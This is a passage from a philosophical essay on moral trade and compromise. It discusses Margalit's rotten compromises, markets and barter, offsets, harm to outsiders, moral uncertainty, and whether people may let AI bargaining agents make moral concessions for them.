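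A compromise can be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, a mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks a decent German government could have made a moral argument for the same demand, even if the argument was flawed. The agreement was rotten because it was made with Hitler, whose movement rejected the shared humanity that morality depends on.

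The terms can also make a compromise rotten. The US Constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery. Margalit judges this compromise by whether the framers could have believed in good faith that a union would help to end slavery, and how soon. He sets the limit at about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of one generation for the benefit of the next. James Madison defended the twenty-year import clause by pointing out that the old arrangement had no end date. Margalit doesn't find that comparison sufficient, and he thinks the clause reached the limit of his test.

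He allows one exception, for a rotten compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. This exception has a surprising result when two agents bargain. Suppose Irene has evidence that a mining company uses forced labour, and the company's agent offers to give $10 million for malaria nets if she keeps it to herself. Irene cares most about malaria, and the nets might save 2,000 lives. Both sides would gain by their own standards, so an agent that considered only their value models would recommend the deal.

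Margalit wrote about states, but a mine that runs on forced labour seems close enough for his test to apply. The deal would maintain systematic cruelty, and the workers have no say in it. The exception doesn't apply, because malaria is neither cruel nor humiliating. By his test, Irene should refuse, although 2,000 people may die. He singles out cruelty and humiliation because they destroy the basis of morality itself, while other evils don't. That explains why they are especially bad, but anyone who counts lives will want to know why they should outweigh any number of deaths from disease.

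The ban is also less absolute than it sounds. A review in Commonweal notes that Margalit finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's, because Stalin's, though cruel, didn't reject the idea of a shared humanity in the same way. An agent applying the test would have to find out whom the other agent worked for and then judge what kind of evil that party represented, rather than check a list of forbidden partners.

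Victoria and Paul's deal passes the test easily, because it supports no cruel system and leaves her free to campaign against factory farms. Suppose instead that animal charities promised not to campaign against cages for 30 years in return for cages a third larger. The definition of humiliation covers only human beings, so the test doesn't strictly apply. If we extend it to animals, the promise looks rotten, because it would help maintain the cages for about one human generation and many generations of hens. The charities could still defend it if they honestly believed that their campaign would fail and that the hens would otherwise be much worse off.

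### Money and barter

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, argues that buying and selling can corrupt some goods by teaching people to value them in the wrong way. One of his examples is a Swiss village that was a possible site for nuclear waste. In a 1993 survey, 51 percent of residents said they would accept the waste, but only 25 percent said so when the question included a yearly payment to each resident. Sandel thinks the payment made accepting the waste seem like taking a bribe rather than doing a civic duty.

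The philosopher Debra Satz objects to only some markets. She asks whether people on one side are desperate, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the market seriously harms them or society. She worries especially about markets that stop people from standing as equals.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue against such limits, claiming that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They also point out that payment means different things in different cultures, so a community that finds it insulting could perhaps learn to see it differently. The first argument is a good defence of the stranger who charges Victoria for giving up meat, since he could give it up for nothing. It doesn't help Irene, because hiding evidence of forced labour would be wrong even without the donation. It also doesn't address the problem in the Swiss village, where paying people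 might be permissible and still leave fewer of them willing to help.

The economist Alvin Roth takes the more practical view that when people find a transaction repugnant, their reaction limits which markets can exist, whether or not they are right. US law bans the sale of kidneys, for example, but allows hospitals to arrange exchanges between patients. If a woman can't use her husband's kidney and a stranger can't use his sister's, the two patients may be able to swap donors.

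This suggests that people will object less to deals like Victoria and Paul's than to cash payments for the same behaviour. Barter avoids the complaint that money itself is insulting. But if a service arranged thousands of such deals, it would soon have a going rate, perhaps $400 to charity for a year without meat. Someone who shares Sandel's worry could then object to the rate, even though neither party receives any money.

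Satz's concerns apply to barter just as much as to sales. Suppose a charity offers food to a hungry village if the villagers give up a ceremony that the charity's donors dislike. No money changes hands, but the villagers can hardly refuse. A service that banned cash could therefore still arrange exploitative trades. Delegation could add to the problem if the villagers' agent accepts terms that they don't understand.

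### Paying to make up for a wrong

Alex, who wants to fly to Paris and offset twice the emissions, is in effect trading with himself. The philosopher John Broome defends ordinary carbon offsets, arguing that someone who cancels all her emissions does no harm. Carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so preventing a ton in one place can make up for emitting a ton in another. Sandel is more suspicious. He compares offsets to the indulgences the medieval Church sold to sinners, and worries that people will pay and go on living as before.

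Broome's defence is hard to extend to meat. Suppose Victoria eats chicken at her sister's wedding and pays two strangers not to eat any. Fewer chickens die, but she still eats one. If she avoids meat only to reduce total suffering, she can accept this. But if she thinks she wrongs the bird she eats, sparing two others doesn't put that right, just as saving two patients doesn't permit a surgeon to kill a third.

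Offsets can also encourage people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Without them, Alex would have stayed in Boston. Suppose his flight emits one ton of carbon dioxide and he pays to prevent two, but only a fraction f of the offsets prevent emissions that would really have happened. The trip then adds

1 − 2f

tons to the atmosphere. If fewer than half of the offsets are genuine, he has made matters worse while believing that he has improved them. AI agents could offer people offsets for almost anything, and each would need the same counterfactual trust that is so hard to establish between Victoria and Paul.

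### People outside the deal

Even a deal that both parties rightly welcome can make the world worse according to everyone else's moral views. Ord accepts that this could happen often enough to outweigh the benefits, but he thinks it very unlikely if people of all views trade enough. He also expects many deals to please outsiders. Most people, for example, would presumably be glad to see Rebecca and Christopher's $2,000 go to Oxfam.

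The condition that people of all views take part matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten moral views, and each deal is between followers of two of them. The deal is worth 5 points to each of those two views and costs each of the other eight 1 point, with every view using its own scale. If all ten trade equally often, each takes part in one deal in five. Its average gain per deal is

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

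If followers of a view take part in only one deal in ten, they lose an average of 0.4 points per deal by their own standards. They need to take part in at least one deal in six to break even. If they never take part, they lose one point per deal, or a million points after a million deals, even though every trader was satisfied.

People may be left out because they are poor, or because their convictions forbid bargaining. Their losses could be smaller than in this example, and they would gain if most deals happened to please them. But agents will look for concessions that require little sacrifice from their principals, and often the sacrifice is small because the harm falls on somebody else. Two governments might easily agree on where to bury toxic waste if it won't leak for 200 years.

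Those future people can't send an agent, and neither can animals. Forethought points out that groups of people often ended their own mistreatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, whereas chickens can't organise, and developers could design digital minds that never complained. Victoria can bargain on behalf of Paul's chickens, but a species that nobody cares about would get nothing, however much it suffered.

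Agents could try to take outsiders into account. Levine and colleagues suggest one method for AI systems, which is to imagine everybody following the same rule and ask whether people would accept the result. This method suits harms that build up across many deals. One landowner who lets a neighbour drain a marsh may do little damage, but an agent that imagined every landowner doing the same would see that the birds would have no habitat left.

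Deciding which outsiders' objections should count is harder. If a deal had to benefit every outsider, almost any deal would fail, because somebody would disapprove of it. If agents added up all the disapproval, prejudice could decide the outcome. Williams describes a majority so prejudiced that its members can't bear the presence of a small racial minority that does them no harm. A utilitarian who counted their discomfort might have to favour removing the minority. Williams thinks a consistent utilitarian should ignore such feelings, since they rest on views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

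A trading service would need a similar rule. The rule could give weight to damage a deal does to people or animals, and little or none to an outsider's dislike of how the parties live. This would stop a hostile majority from blocking a deal between two members of a minority. But many moral disagreements are about what counts as damage. Someone who thinks abortion kills a person won't accept that she merely dislikes how other people live.

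### When one side is right

If Victoria is right about animals, bargaining over them with someone who is wrong may seem strange. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, considers a politician, Jane, who has the best position on abortion and enough votes to put it into law. May argues that sincere disagreement alone gives Jane no reason to concede anything. If an opponent shows her that a middle position is better, she should change her mind, but that is a correction rather than a compromise. Otherwise, her only reasons to concede are pragmatic, such as needing the votes.

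This argument does little to undermine moral trade, because the reasons for trading are pragmatic. Victoria gives to the poor because fewer animals will suffer if she does, not because she thinks Paul's opinion of animals deserves respect. The argument is more of a problem for an agent that meets the other side halfway simply because the middle seems fair.

*How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* (Kappel, 2018) argues that disagreement can change which policy is best overall. Suppose Adele's policy would be ideal if everyone accepted it, but Betty and many others don't. Respect for them and a concern for fair procedure may be reasons for a policy between Adele's and Betty's. If these reasons are strong enough, the middle policy is best overall. *What does morality require when we disagree?* adds that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we disagree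 with, and that we could have such a reason only if disagreement can affect which position is right. Both replies are most persuasive for laws that bind everyone, and less so for Paul's diet, which binds nobody else.

Moral uncertainty gives people another reason to compromise. Suppose an onlooker doesn't know whether Tomasik's deep ecologists or his animal welfarists are right. On each view, she scores that camp's best future as 100 and the rival camp's best future as 0. If the camps race with even chances of winning, she expects a score of 50 on the correct view, whichever it is. A deal that scores 60 on both views gives her 60 for certain, so she should prefer it.

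The case for a deal is weaker if one camp already has full control. If the ecologists do, and she is 70 percent sure they are right, leaving them in control has an expected score of 70, so a deal with an expected score of 60 would be a mistake. She should want the ecologists to share control only if she is less than 60 percent sure of their view, and few ecologists would be that unsure of it themselves. The calculation also assumes that the two views have equally much at stake, which their followers may well dispute.

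Even if nobody holds the correct moral view, Ord doubts that trade would make things worse, because people's views probably cluster near the truth. He adds that if those views led people away from it, moral education and strength of will would also do harm. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks trade is especially dangerous, but it is less reassuring when nearly everyone with power makes the same mistake. For example, European merchants and planters in 1700 could have made thousands of moral trades with one another without changing slavery.

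Forethought separates the gains from trade on the correct view from how good the world is on that view after trading. How good the world is depends heavily on how many resources people with the correct view have before they start trading. If the correct view is linear, followers of other linear views will be its main competitors. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. Even then, the altruists would have to agree on what was good.

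Bargaining may also discourage people from looking for the truth. If Paul came to care about animals, the poor would lose Victoria's $400, so he has a reason to avoid films about slaughterhouses. Forethought suggests that people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests. In Paul's case, learning such facts would hurt the poor, so staying ignorant might even seem generous.

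Victoria may also stop arguing with him, since paying is easier. She could reduce the problem by promising to keep up her donation for a year if he changes his mind. He could then watch the film without risking the donation, although she would be paying for something she might have had for free.

### Letting an agent compromise on one's conscience

Williams says that utilitarianism turns a person into a channel between everyone's projects and the best overall decision. A bargaining agent is very nearly such a channel. Victoria's concessions are still her own when the software does the calculating, so the objection still applies to her. Lepora and Goodin define complicity as requiring somebody else's wrongdoing, and a program that follows her instructions isn't obviously somebody else. If Irene had authorised her agent to accept the mining company's offer, she could hardly say that she had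 only contributed to a wrong that the agent committed.

People do let others compromise for them in politics. *Political integrity and dirty hands* treats a disposition to compromise as an essential part of a politician's integrity, and questions whether we should judge politicians by the standards of private morality. Politicians work among people with incompatible values, so they have to compromise. This defence is weaker for Victoria's agent because it represents only her. She could hold to her convictions in her own conduct, even if a senator who did so would get nothing done.

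A closer comparison may be a patient who authorises a relative to make medical decisions for her if she loses consciousness. The relative may have to decide whether she lives or dies, and most people think this is acceptable. The case shows that handing over a grave moral decision isn't always wrong. But the relative decides because the patient can't, whereas Victoria can decide for herself and may simply find it tedious to read so many offers.

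Margalit thinks we should judge people more by their compromises than by their ideals, because "compromises tell us who we are". If an agent makes 300 small concessions a year on Victoria's behalf and she never reads them, we learn very little about her from them, and she misses the chance to find out what she really cares about.

He also distinguishes two kinds of compromise. In the thin sense, any price both sides will accept is a compromise, even if one side gets nearly all the gain. In the fuller sense, both sides make real concessions, and each may also recognise the other's view as legitimate. Two agents can easily reach a thin compromise without their principals hearing about each other. For the fuller kind, Victoria would at least have to know what Paul believes and what he gave up.

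None of this rules out delegation. Victoria can let her agent search for partners, turn down offers and haggle over whether she gives $380 or $400, because she has already accepted that kind of deal. It is much harder to justify letting the agent decide for her, for the first time, that larger cages are worth thirty years of silence. She may have no settled view on that until somebody asks her, so even a perfect record of her past convictions might not contain the answer.
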